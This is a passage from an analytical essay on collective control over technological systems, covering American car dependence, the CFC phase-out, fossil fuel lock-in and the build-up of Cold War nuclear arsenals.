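The industry and its allies in local safety groups turned to ridicule instead. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and a jaywalker was someone who did not know how to walk in a city. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling people they were jaywalking. At a New York safety parade, a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown playing a jaywalker. In 1915 the New York Times had called the word "truly shocking", but by 1924 it was in a standard dictionary.

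The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, also set up an accident news service. Newspapers filled in its forms, and it sent back statistics on who had been at fault. Before the first forms had come back, George Graham, one of the Chamber's leaders, said that pedestrians caused most accidents. Within months, a New York traffic magistrate noticed that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90 percent of accidents.

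Other cities copied the traffic code that Los Angeles adopted. A traffic commission led by a Studebaker sales manager hired a Harvard doctoral student, Miller McClintock, to write the code, which took effect in January 1925. It confined downtown pedestrians to crosswalks and made them obey signals. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while every radio station explained the rules. Police then blew whistles at offenders so that passers-by would laugh at them. By 1930 most Americans agreed, some grudgingly, that busy streets were mainly for cars.

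This is strong evidence of what the industry wanted and did, but weaker evidence of how much difference it made. The number of cars in the United States rose from 8.1 million in 1920 to 23.1 million in 1929, so millions of people were becoming drivers anyway. The automobile club's own organiser admitted that pedestrian control was easy to sell to a "motor-minded" population. Another historian, Scott Bottles, concluded that the public simply chose the car. But parents could want both a car and a street where their children could play, and buying a car showed only that they wanted the car.

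### Did General Motors kill the streetcar?

In 1974 Bradford Snell, a lawyer working for the US Senate, offered a simpler explanation. He told senators that General Motors (GM) and its allies had destroyed the country's electric streetcars and replaced them with buses so unpleasant that people bought cars. The story became popular, and it has some basis in fact.

From the late 1930s, GM, Firestone, Mack and two oil companies paid more than nine million dollars for shares in National City Lines and its affiliates, which bought up local transport companies. According to the Seventh Circuit's ruling in *United States v. National City Lines* (1951), they paid above the market price. In return, the transport companies promised that they would buy buses, tyres and fuel only from these investors, and that any new equipment would run on gasoline. By 1947 the group controlled 46 systems in 45 cities.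 A jury convicted the companies of conspiring to monopolise the sale of supplies to those systems, but acquitted them of conspiring to take control of the systems and shut out rival suppliers.

The timing does not fit Snell's story. *General Motors and the Demise of Streetcars* (Slater, 1997) points out that streetcar ridership peaked in 1920. By 1937, half of the American cities with public transport had only buses. British operators had abandoned 57 street railways by 1939, and GM had no part in running buses there. Buses did not need rails or overhead wires, so a company facing a large repair bill often found it cheaper to switch. Many passengers liked the change. On ten Manhattan routes that a GM affiliate converted in 1936, ridership rose by 62 percent in the first year.

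Slater argues only one side of the case. American Heritage's *Streetcar Conspiracy* argues the other, that the switch to buses accelerated the loss of passengers after the Second World War. Cudahy (1998), in *General Motors and Mass Transit...Again*, remembers the new buses as more comfortable but argues that public policy contributed to the change along with economics. Slater's own evidence supports this. Cities made streetcar companies pave the streets they used and charge the same fare for short and long trips, which gave buses an advantage.

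GM's money may have sped up the change in some of those 45 cities, but it cannot explain the decline of streetcars, which began nearly twenty years earlier and happened in Britain too. Replacing streetcars with good buses also does not by itself make a city dependent on cars.

### How car dependence sustains itself

*The political economy of car dependence* (Mattioli, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) calls a transport system car-dependent when people meet many of their needs by driving and the alternatives have largely disappeared. Once a city starts to become car-dependent, each change in that direction makes the next more likely.

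Many American cities have required builders to provide parking with each new shop, office or block of flats. A parking space with its share of the access lane takes up about 30 square metres, which is more than many offices allow for each worker, so buildings end up farther apart, with car parks between them. New roads make cheap land on the edge of the city easier to reach, so houses and shops spread outwards. People who used to walk to a shop in ten minutes may now take just as long to drive to one.

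Public transport then loses passengers. Suppose a bus route carries 240 people an hour in six buses of 40. If a quarter of them buy cars, the remaining 180 fill only four and a half buses, so the operator cuts the service to four. The average wait rises from five minutes to seven and a half, so more passengers buy cars and the operator cuts the service again. Spreading houses out has a similar effect, because fewer people live within walking distance of each stop.

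Owning a car also changes how people compare costs. Owners have already paid for the car and its insurance, so one more trip costs them little more than the fuel, while every bus trip costs a fare. People without cars have to spend more time travelling or give up jobs they can't reach. *Zero car growth*, a discussion paper from 2020, says that the US economy is largely organized around households having access to cars, at high cost to the people who must own and maintain them.

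Mattioli and colleagues focus mainly on who gains from this. Since the 1920s manufacturers have made car bodies from pressed steel, a method that is cheap at high volume but needs enormous factories. A plant has to run at about 85 percent of capacity to break even, so companies keep making cars almost regardless of demand. Profit margins fell from 20 to 30 percent in the 1920s to less than 5 percent in the 2000s, which made sales volume even more important. Governments depend on the industry for jobs and taxes, so they often help it before anyone lobbies them. Road builders, oil companies and motoring clubs press for more roads. New roads attract more traffic, and the resulting congestion becomes an argument for building more.

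Government policy also helped create the suburbs. From the 1930s the Federal Housing Administration favoured loans for detached suburban houses over homes in city centres, partly to revive demand during the Depression. People who moved to the suburbs came to rely on driving and voted for politicians who protected it.

Mattioli and colleagues conclude that sprawl results more from the car system's capture of the state than from what citizens prefer. Their review shows who benefits more convincingly than it supports this conclusion. Suburban voters who defend cheap parking are citizens with preferences, even if living in a suburb helped to form them. Mattioli and colleagues also write that people would keep many of their driving habits even if companies stopped advertising and lobbying. This is the kind of momentum Hughes found in the electric utilities, except that here tens of millions of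 households hold the investments.

### The Dutch change course

Dutch cities were heading the same way in the 1950s and 1960s. Planners widened roads, parked cars filled the squares, and cycling declined steeply. In 1972 crashes killed more than 3,200 people in a country of about 13 million, and in the worst years more than 400 of the dead were children. That year the journalist Vic Langenhoff, whose young daughter had died in a crash on her way to school, published an article headlined "Stop de Kindermoord" ("stop the child murder"). A campaign took its name from the headline. Its members blocked dangerous streets so children could play in them, and pressed politicians for safer designs.

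In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut off supplies to the Netherlands. The government banned Sunday driving for about two months, and people walked and cycled on empty motorways. Reducing car traffic would now save scarce fuel as well as lives, which gave the campaigners more allies.

Residents and planners in Delft had already begun turning residential streets into *woonerven*, or "living yards". Bends, trees and benches slow drivers to walking pace, and pedestrians may use the whole width of the street. Dutch law recognised the design in 1976. The national government paid for trial cycle routes in The Hague and Tilburg, and Delft built a complete network in the 1980s. From the 1990s, road authorities put 30 km/h limits on many more residential streets and separated cyclists from fast traffic elsewhere.

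The Dutch approach was more practical than Cincinnati's. It restricted motorists less, because a governor would have slowed every car everywhere, while the Dutch slowed cars only where people lived. It also worked on drivers who ignored speed limits, since they still had to slow down for a sharp bend. The Dutch own more than three times as many cars as they did in 1970, but on many streets they cannot drive them fast.

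In 1972 about 26 of every 100,000 Americans died on the roads, and about 24 or 25 of every 100,000 Dutch people. By 2023 the American rate had fallen by about half, to about 12, and the Dutch rate by more than four-fifths, to just under 4.

Street design is only part of the reason Americans die on the roads at a higher rate than the Dutch. Americans drive about twice as far per person, which by itself would roughly double their death rate. They also drive heavier vehicles, start younger and may legally drink more before driving. Dutch deaths began to fall in 1973, before most of the rebuilding, and within about two years the country had introduced a strict alcohol limit, compulsory front seat belts and helmets for moped riders. But Americans drive farther partly because of how the two countries built their cities, so subtracting all the extra driving would understate the effect of design.

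The Dutch also had an easier starting point. Their towns were old, compact and flat, and many people still cycled even when cycling was least popular. An American suburb built in the 1960s has no earlier street life to restore, and its shops may be too far away for any cycle path to help much.

### New York's congestion charge

The best recent American evidence comes from Manhattan. Since 5 January 2025, most drivers have paid $9 a day to enter the area south of 60th Street at peak hours, and trucks have paid more. The state legislature had approved the charge in 2019. The governor suspended it in 2024, just before it was due to start, then brought it back at a lower price.

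Traffic in New York's congestion zone fell by about 11 percent in the first year, or about 73,000 vehicles a day, according to figures from the city's transport authority in Bloomberg's *NYC Taxis and Buses Pick Up Speed With Congestion Toll* (2026). *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) used Google Maps data and found that traffic moved faster both inside the zone and on roads outside it. Later slides on the same research put the improvement inside the zone at about 10 percent and reported that most of the benefit went to people whose trips did not incur the charge. Humphreys, whose 2026 study examined ambulance response times, told Fortune (2026) that it had not found the shift of traffic to other areas that opponents had predicted.

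The effect on air quality is less certain. Streetsblog NYC's *How Congestion Pricing Proved the Haters Wrong* (2026) reports that Cornell researchers found 22 percent less pollution in the zone during the first six months, but Cook and colleagues found little effect. A fall of 22 percent seems large for an 11 percent cut in traffic, since heating, cooking and construction also pollute the air. The economic harm that opponents feared has not appeared. Vital City's *Congestion Pricing, One Year In* calls the charge a qualified success and notes that businesses have not left Manhattan, although drivers and passengers paid about $700 million in tolls.

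Manhattan is the least car-dependent place in the United States, and most people who work there already arrived by train, bus or subway before the congestion charge began. The charge shows that an American city can take back some street space once drivers have an alternative. It is a poor guide to what would happen in Phoenix or Houston, where most drivers have no alternative. However, *Overcoming urban car dependence* reports that car ownership is still rising in most societies.

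### Chosen, imposed or neither?

An organised minority did much to impose the street rules of the 1920s, which disadvantaged pedestrians. Federal officials deliberately encouraged suburban housing from the 1930s. But nobody chose the car-dependent city as a whole, or decided that a family in Houston should need two cars. Both resulted from local parking rules, road projects and millions of house purchases over decades.

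The car system less clearly went against what Americans wanted. Many hated the deaths, and later generations fought to keep motorways out of their neighbourhoods. Yet most households bought cars, and Cincinnati's voters rejected a clear chance to restrain them. Attempts at correction have had mixed results. The campaign for speed governors failed, but protesters stopped some urban motorways and New York got its congestion charge. The system also still depends on people driving, although one person who gives up a car in a spread-out suburb does not change it and may lose a job.

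By the four tests, American car dependence is not a clear loss of collective control, though it comes closer than the electric utilities did. The Dutch case makes it hard to blame the car itself. It also shows a limit to the protection people get from being needed. Car companies needed drivers as customers and politicians needed them as voters, but neither needed children on foot in the same way. Dutch streets became safer after adults organised on the children's behalf.

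## CFCs and fossil fuels: one harm to the atmosphere stopped, one not

The carbon dioxide (CO2) from a car in Houston spreads around the planet, and much of it stays in the air for centuries, so it also harms people in other countries and children not yet born. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals once used in refrigerators and spray cans, spread in the same way. In 1987 governments agreed to limit CFCs, and by 2010 they had banned nearly all new production. In 1992 many of the same governments signed a treaty on climate change, but CO2 emissions from fossil fuels kept rising. Comparing the two cases should help show what made correction possible.

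### A warning eleven years ahead of the hole

CFCs were popular because they do not burn, poison people or react with much. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone because they are so stable. Nothing in the lower air breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone, leaving ordinary oxygen, then loses the atom it took and can react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way. Ozone absorbs the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so losing it would lead to more cases.

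The industry disputed the theory. DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and campaigned against early rules. Many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays anyway, and the United States banned most of them in 1978. But factories used more and more CFCs in refrigerators and insulating foam and to clean electronics, and by the mid-1980s world output had recovered.

In 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third, a loss nobody had predicted. When negotiators met in Montreal in September 1987, research aircraft were still gathering the evidence that CFCs had caused the loss. Governments acted on a theory and an alarming measurement before anyone had proved the two were connected.

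### Why countries joined the Montreal Protocol and stayed

The Montreal Protocol first required rich countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century, which was too little to save the ozone layer. It worked because members could tighten it. Scientific panels report to them regularly, and members can speed up the cuts for a chemical the treaty already covers without each country ratifying the change. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010.

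CFCs were easier to control because a couple of dozen companies made nearly all of the world's supply. Governments could regulate a few factories instead of hundreds of millions of refrigerator owners. The biggest of these companies also made other chemicals and could expect to sell the replacements. When DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, it had a good commercial reason to want every competitor bound by the same rules.

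The treaty also made it costly to stay out. Members agreed to stop trading CFCs with non-members, and later to stop importing goods from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that exported such refrigerators and refused to join would lose another market each time a country joined. Each country that gave up CFCs therefore gave the others more reason to do the same, whereas in the example of the twenty kingdoms and the terrible weapon, each king who armed gave the others more reason to arm.

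Penalties alone would have been hard on countries that had barely begun to use refrigerators. China and India stayed out of the treaty until 1990, when members created the Multilateral Fund to pay the extra cost of switching. Both joined within two years. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch*, United Nations agencies and the World Bank carry out most of the fund's projects. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reports that in November 2026 members agreed on US$695 million for the fund's next three years, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier.

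This was good design, but the problem was also unusually easy. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the ozone and climate treaties in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). He used US government estimates from the 1980s that put the cost of the Montreal Protocol to the United States at $21 billion and the benefit, mostly from avoided cancers, at more than $3.5 trillion. If every other country had refused to act, the United States would still have gained about $1.4 trillion by cutting its own CFCs, some 65 times the cost, so it did not need to trust other countries to cut theirs.

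### Catching a cheat from the air

A ban depends on its members' ability to detect violations. CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make foam insulation, provided the most serious test of this. By 2010 the treaty had banned new production everywhere, and governments were reporting essentially none. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked CFC-11, so scientists expected its concentration in the atmosphere to fall at a steady, predictable rate.

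Montzka, Dutton and colleagues found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. Leaks from old equipment could not easily explain a rise, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

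To find out where the gas was coming from, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used stations on islands in South Korea and Japan. The instruments recorded a spike when the wind blew from a region that was emitting the gas, and the researchers used weather models to trace the air backwards. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, enough to explain at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. Nobody has located all of the rest, partly because few stations were close enough to detect it.

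The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile contacted Chinese foam companies, several of which admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. China's government inspected factories, seized chemicals and prosecuted offenders. Follow-up studies in 2021 found that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019 and that emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level. Independent measurement mattered more here than the treaty's own reporting system, which had shown nothing wrong.

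That ability to notice is not secure. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the means of tracking long-term recovery are disappearing. According to the Ozone Secretariat's account of the November 2026 meeting, members discussed new stations, especially in the Global South, but could not agree on how to run them. They also discussed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, because the atmosphere contains more of it than would be expected from countries' reports. They encouraged voluntary sharing of measurements and asked the scientists for more analysis.

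### When the ozone layer will recover

Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 international scientific assessment. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* repeats these dates. NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, lists the next full report as due at the end of 2026 on its page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

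The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was small, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, because a powerful ring of winds kept the Antarctic air cold. NOAA (2026) still expects recovery later this century. It quotes a scientist's estimate that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air still held as much ozone-depleting chemical as it did in 2000.

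One exemption in the treaty could delay recovery. It lets companies use ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks, or ingredients for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that about 3.6 percent escapes and that feedstock use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's summary, *Repair delayed* (2026). The paper estimates that this could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by seven years, to about 2073. That implies recovery in about 2066 without the delay, rather than the WMO's 2040, so the two forecasts evidently measure recovery differently. The seven-year delay is therefore the more useful figure.

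Members postponed a decision on feedstocks at their 2025 meeting, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). They have closed larger gaps in the treaty before. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate, so in 2016 members extended the treaty to cover HFCs. The Ozone Secretariat's briefing note *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

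By the four tests, people kept collective control over CFCs, even though the damage to the ozone layer will outlast their use by decades because they stay in the air for so long. Nobody chose the damage and hardly anyone wanted it, but the attempt to correct it worked.

### Fossil fuels since 1990

The world emitted almost 23 billion tonnes of CO2 from fossil fuels and cement in 1990. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects 38.2 billion tonnes for 2026, about two-thirds more. The 2026 figure is 0.4 percent lower than in 2025, but emissions from deforestation and other land-use changes rose, bringing the projected total to 43.3 billion tonnes. That would be the highest total in history, according to Katz-Rosene (2026) in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before*.

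None of the features that helped with CFCs was present when countries signed the climate treaty in 1992. Thousands of companies and many governments produced coal, oil and gas, and nearly everyone used them for heat, food, transport or power. Replacements were expensive or did not exist. The treaty had no trade penalties and set no binding limits. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target.

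The incentives were different too. Suppose a country would suffer 2 percent of the world's damage from warming. It could spend $10 billion on cuts that prevent $100 billion of damage worldwide, but only $2 billion of that benefit would be its own. Every country can be in this position at once, so all of them may hold back from cuts that would leave them all better off. Sunstein cited an estimate that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. That estimate is out of date, because later research has mostly raised estimates of the damage from warming and clean energy has become much cheaper. But it helps explain what politicians did then. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or leave developing countries without targets.

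### Carbon lock-in

In *Understanding Carbon Lock-in* (2000), the economist Gregory Unruh argued that a "techno-institutional complex" had tied industrial economies to fossil fuels. Petrol cars made roads and filling stations worth building, which made petrol cars more useful. Engineers learned to work on them, unions and trade associations defended them, and governments came to depend on fuel taxes and wrote rules on the assumption that fossil fuel use would continue. This resembles Arthur's model of lock-in, but Unruh gave much more weight to governments, whose ministries and tax codes can protect an old technology for decades without the risk of bankruptcy that companies face.

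In a sequel two years later, Unruh distinguished three ways of dealing with such a system. People can capture the pollution and leave everything else alone, replace some parts while keeping the overall design, or replace the whole system. By this classification, the world solved the CFC problem in the second way. Refrigerators use a new fluid but keep the same basic design, and their owners may not notice the difference. Replacing coal, oil and gas means changing power stations, steelworks, heating and almost every vehicle.

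Cutting fossil fuel emissions is slower because the equipment lasts for decades. Suppose a company opens a 1,000-megawatt coal plant that generates 5 million megawatt-hours a year, equivalent to 5,000 hours at full power. At 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, it emits 4.5 million tonnes a year, or 180 million tonnes over forty years. Researchers call this total the plant's committed emissions. The Global Carbon Project estimates that people can emit another 150 billion tonnes before warming reaches 1.5°C. About 830 such plants would use that up over their lifetimes.

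Coal plants can stay open even when cheaper alternatives exist. If coal power costs $70 per megawatt-hour, including $35 for fuel and upkeep, and solar power costs $50, a company will not build a new coal plant. But the owner of an existing plant has already spent the other $35, so the owner will keep running it until a rival can sell power for less than $35.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*, did this calculation for the whole world and estimated that the power stations, factories, vehicles and buildings that existed in 2018 would emit another 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if people used them as they had in the past. The estimates ranged from 226 to 1,479 billion tonnes, depending on how long the equipment lasts and how heavily people use it. Power plants then planned or under construction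 would add 188 billion. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2022 report, which drew on this research, gave a central figure of 660 billion and a narrower range of 460 to 890 billion.

Part of this has already been emitted, since fossil emissions from 2018 to 2026 came to roughly 330 billion tonnes. Even if all of that came from equipment that existed in 2018, about 330 billion tonnes would still be to come, more than twice the remaining budget for 1.5°C, and people have built a good deal more equipment since then. But owners can close a plant before it has run for forty years. Britain got about 40 percent of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal power station in 2024. Committed emissions are a measure of how much people would have to give up to change course, rather than a forecast.

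### What the oil companies knew

Ignorance can explain only the early years of fossil fuel use. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) compared every global warming projection they could find that ExxonMobil scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. They judged 63 to 83 percent of the projections accurate, depending on the method. On average, the company's scientists projected 0.20°C of warming per decade, close to what happened. The scientists also expected human-caused warming to be detectable by about 2000.

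ExxonMobil's public statements were less candid. In an earlier study, Supran and Oreskes looked at texts that took a position on human-caused warming. About 80 percent of the company's internal documents acknowledged it, while about 80 percent of its paid newspaper articles expressed doubt. ExxonMobil rejects the conclusion that it misled the public.

This is good evidence that one very large company understood the harm and worked to delay a response, but it does not show how much harm the delay caused. Independent scientists had reached and published the same conclusions, and American presidents had received warnings about CO2 since the 1960s. DuPont also resisted regulation for more than a decade after 1974, but governments regulated CFCs anyway. The oil companies' campaign probably mattered more than DuPont's because they were asking voters to believe something convenient.

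### Is control returning?

Solar power is the best reason to think so. Between 2010 and 2024, the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90 percent, and the price of lithium-ion batteries fell slightly further. Manufacturers learn to make panels more cheaply by making more of them. Each time the total number of solar panels ever made has doubled, their price has fallen by about a fifth, so ten doublings cut it to about 11 percent of the original price (0.8^10). The feedback that once favoured fossil fuels can therefore favour their replacements, after someone has paid for the expensive early stages.

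Governments paid for much of the development of cheap solar power. Gregory Nemet's *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019) describes how several countries contributed in turn. American public money supported early research, and Japan subsidised rooftop panels. From 2000 Germany guaranteed a high price for twenty years to anyone who supplied solar power to the grid, much as American law had guaranteed small power producers a buyer in 1978. Chinese manufacturers built enormous factories to serve the German market, then found a larger market at home. This is the history behind Drago's point that people can deliberately create a substitute. However, no government planned the whole sequence, and Germans paid high electricity bills for a result that mostly benefited other countries.

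Growth in CO2 emissions has slowed but not stopped. The Global Carbon Project finds that total emissions grew by 0.3 percent a year in the past decade, compared with 1.7 percent in the decade before. Solar, wind and electric vehicles are meeting two-thirds of the growth in energy demand, and about half of the emissions they avoid are in China. The project expects emissions in 2026 to fall by 0.9 percent in China and rise by 4.4 percent in India.

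The small decrease in world emissions in 2026 is weaker evidence of a lasting decline than it appears. Oil emissions fell by 1.9 percent, probably as a short-term response to the conflict in Iran, according to the Global Carbon Project, while coal emissions rose by 0.6 percent. Without the drop in oil, the total would have been roughly flat. Glen Peters, one of the project's researchers, says a one-year fall does not mean emissions have peaked unless structural change drives it.

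Future oil demand and warming still depend on government policy. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook 2025* compared two scenarios. In one, governments carry out the policies they have announced as well as those already in law, and oil demand levels off around 2030. In the other, they add nothing to existing laws, and demand keeps growing until 2050. The first leads to about 2.5°C of warming by the end of the century and the second to nearly 3°C. Neither would bring a recovery like the one expected for the ozone layer.

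### Did the system escape, or did some people keep control of it?

Some writers see fossil fuels as a system that nobody can control. Others think companies and rich countries have controlled it well enough, in their own interests, while the people it harms have had no say. The two views imply different remedies, as in the example of the noisy market.

The evidence about ExxonMobil supports the second reading, and so does the position of the people most at risk. People on low-lying islands cannot vote on American or Chinese decisions, and people not yet born cannot vote at all. Like the children in Dutch and American streets, they cannot vote on what endangers them, but most of them also have no parents who can vote in the countries that make these decisions.

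But many people benefit from fossil fuels. When France raised fuel taxes in 2018, protesters in yellow vests, mostly ordinary drivers, blocked roundabouts, and the government dropped the next increase. Nor could one oil company have done much for the climate by ceasing to drill, because competitors would have supplied its customers. The market owner with the loudspeakers, by contrast, could have ended the noise alone.

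Both readings are partly right, one within countries and the other between them. Governments have shown they can cut their countries' emissions when enough voters and companies accept it. The Global Carbon Project notes that countries on every continent are now doing so while their economies grow. Governments that failed were often protecting an industry, its workers or their own revenue, so some people prevailed over others. But no one has had the authority to make countries keep their agreements with each other. The European Union's carbon charge on goods such as steel and cement imported from January 2026 is an early attempt to supply the trade penalty that the climate treaties lack.

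Nobody chose a warmer planet, and most governments have said since 1992 that they do not want one. But people did want the energy, which makes the second test harder to apply than it was for CFCs. More than thirty years of attempts at correction have slowed the growth of emissions but not reversed it. By the four tests, fossil fuels therefore come closer to a loss of collective control than farming, cars or the electric utilities, although the loss may be temporary because clean energy has become cheaper. The emissions would stop if people stopped burning fuel, but most of the warming would remain for centuries. The system has also depended on people at every step, as miners, drivers, taxpayers and customers, which gave many of them a reason to defend it.

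## Nuclear weapons

Hardly anyone wanted a nuclear war, and the leaders who ordered nuclear weapons mostly hoped never to use them. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands, and their warning systems falsely reported an attack several times. Whether the arms race escaped the control of the governments that ran it is a separate question from whether the weapons ever came close to being used without a human decision.

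### From six warheads to seventy thousand

At the end of 1945 the world had six nuclear warheads, all American. It had 374 in 1950, 3,267 in 1955 and 22,069 in 1960, according to *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table from the Indian disarmament group CNDP. The total peaked at about 70,300 in 1986. The regularly updated *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) gives a total of about 12,187 at the start of 2026, divided among nine countries.

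The American and Soviet stockpiles only partly followed the usual pattern of an arms race, in which each side responds to the other's last move. In 1960 the United States had 20,434 warheads and the Soviet Union 1,605. Americans were reacting partly to weapons they feared the Soviets might have. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president that year on a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour, but the United States turned out to be ahead. The American stockpile stopped growing in the mid-1960s and later shrank, while the Soviet one kept growing for another twenty years, to about 40,000 warheads.

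### How targets created a demand for weapons

American planners used a list of targets and a standard of damage to work out how many weapons they needed. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute, indicate that in 1960 the standard for Soviet nuclear sites was a 90 percent chance of severe damage. If a single weapon had a 60 percent chance of reaching and destroying its target, two would raise the chance to 84 percent and three to about 94 percent, so a hundred targets would need three hundred weapons. The historian David Rosenberg found evidence, cited in Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), that planners wanted as much as 97 percent for the first 200 targets. In this example, that would take a fourth weapon per target, which adds less than four percentage points.

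The planners also underestimated the damage each weapon would do, because they counted mainly blast and largely ignored fire. By their criteria, destroying a city like Nagasaki would take three 80-kiloton weapons, though a single 22-kiloton bomb had devastated Nagasaki itself.

The list of targets kept growing, partly because every new missile on one side was a new target for the other. Suppose each side has 100 missiles with one warhead each, and wants two warheads for every enemy missile. The first side builds up to 200, so the second needs 400, then the first needs 800, and no number of missiles will satisfy both. In practice politicians could set a limit. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, held the main American land-based missile, the Minuteman, to 1,000, although some generals had wanted several times as many.

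Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's bombers and long-range missiles, had an interest in a long list of targets. Admiral Roy Johnson, deputy director of the targeting staff in the early 1960s, later said that overkill "created the need for more forces, for a larger budget" (quoted in Burr 2007, *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*). The Navy was competing with SAC for money, so Johnson was not a neutral witness, but Army officers and White House scientists made similar complaints at the time.

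Much less is known about Soviet targeting. Soviet generals told interviewers that they had always feared an American first strike in a crisis, so they thought they needed the option of striking first. Burr points out that the American plan contained the same option for the same reason.

### A war plan with few choices

In the late 1950s the American military services made separate nuclear plans that often covered the same targets. General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed a single plan in 1959, with strikes "pre-planned for automatic execution to the maximum extent possible". President Eisenhower agreed, and a staff under the commander of Strategic Air Command (SAC) wrote the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, in a few months. SAC had argued that it should do the work because it had the computers, but a Navy investigation concluded that they did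 less than 5 percent of the targeting.

A US plan for nuclear war took effect in April 1961. If the United States had struck first with everything, it would have sent more than 3,200 weapons against 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. If only the forces on high alert had retaliated, they would have sent 1,706 weapons. Targets included at least 130 cities. The plan had sixteen options, but they differed in warning time and therefore in how many forces could launch, from an immediate launch by the alert force to a launch of everything after 28 hours. The head of the Marine Corps objected that the plan treated all communist countries alike, even any that had stayed out of the war. The journalist Fred Kaplan found an official estimate that the full attack would kill 285 million people.

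Eisenhower said that the first report he received on the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". Rosenberg concluded that Eisenhower shared the Army's and Navy's worries but could not change the course of events. This slightly understates Eisenhower's responsibility, since he approved the target system himself and insisted that the opening strikes be simultaneous. He got the coordinated plan he wanted, but it was more destructive than he wanted.

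McNamara was appalled too. The next plan, which took effect in August 1962, had five main options, some of which spared cities at first, but it still assigned about 80 weapons to the Moscow area. Presidents did not get properly limited options until the late 1970s and early 1980s, about twenty years after McNamara began asking for more flexibility. Ordinary citizens had even less chance to object, since the National Security Archive traces the first mention of the SIOP in the press to 1973, twelve years after it took effect.

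### Who wanted accurate missiles?

More accurate missiles made the arms race more dangerous because they could destroy an enemy's missiles in their silos. By the usual formula, a warhead's effectiveness against a silo is proportional to its explosive yield to the power of two-thirds, divided by the square of the distance by which it misses. Halving that distance therefore increases effectiveness as much as multiplying the yield by eight. Greater accuracy gave each side more reason to fear that the other might strike first, and to launch quickly if it thought an attack had begun.

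The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) that improvements in engineering did not make more accurate missiles inevitable. He traced missile guidance through successive weapons and found that Air Force officers, Navy programme managers, the guidance laboratories that supplied them and others wanted accuracy and organised to get it. American missiles began as fairly accurate weapons for destroying cities and became very accurate ones for destroying silos because these groups won arguments about what missiles were for. Washington Monthly similarly attributed the MX, a large and very accurate missile, more to political conditions in Washington than to military conditions in the world.

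MacKenzie later wrote in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that a persistent pattern of technical change has momentum, "but never momentum *of its own*". People keep it going, partly by expecting it to continue. Some people who disliked accurate missiles did not fight them because they thought no arms agreement could stop them, and their silence helped make the missiles possible.

This is convincing evidence that guidance technology did not develop by itself, but less convincing evidence that governments were in control. A programme that depends on a few hundred determined people can still be very hard for a president to stop, especially if a rival has a similar programme.

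### Could people forget how to build them?

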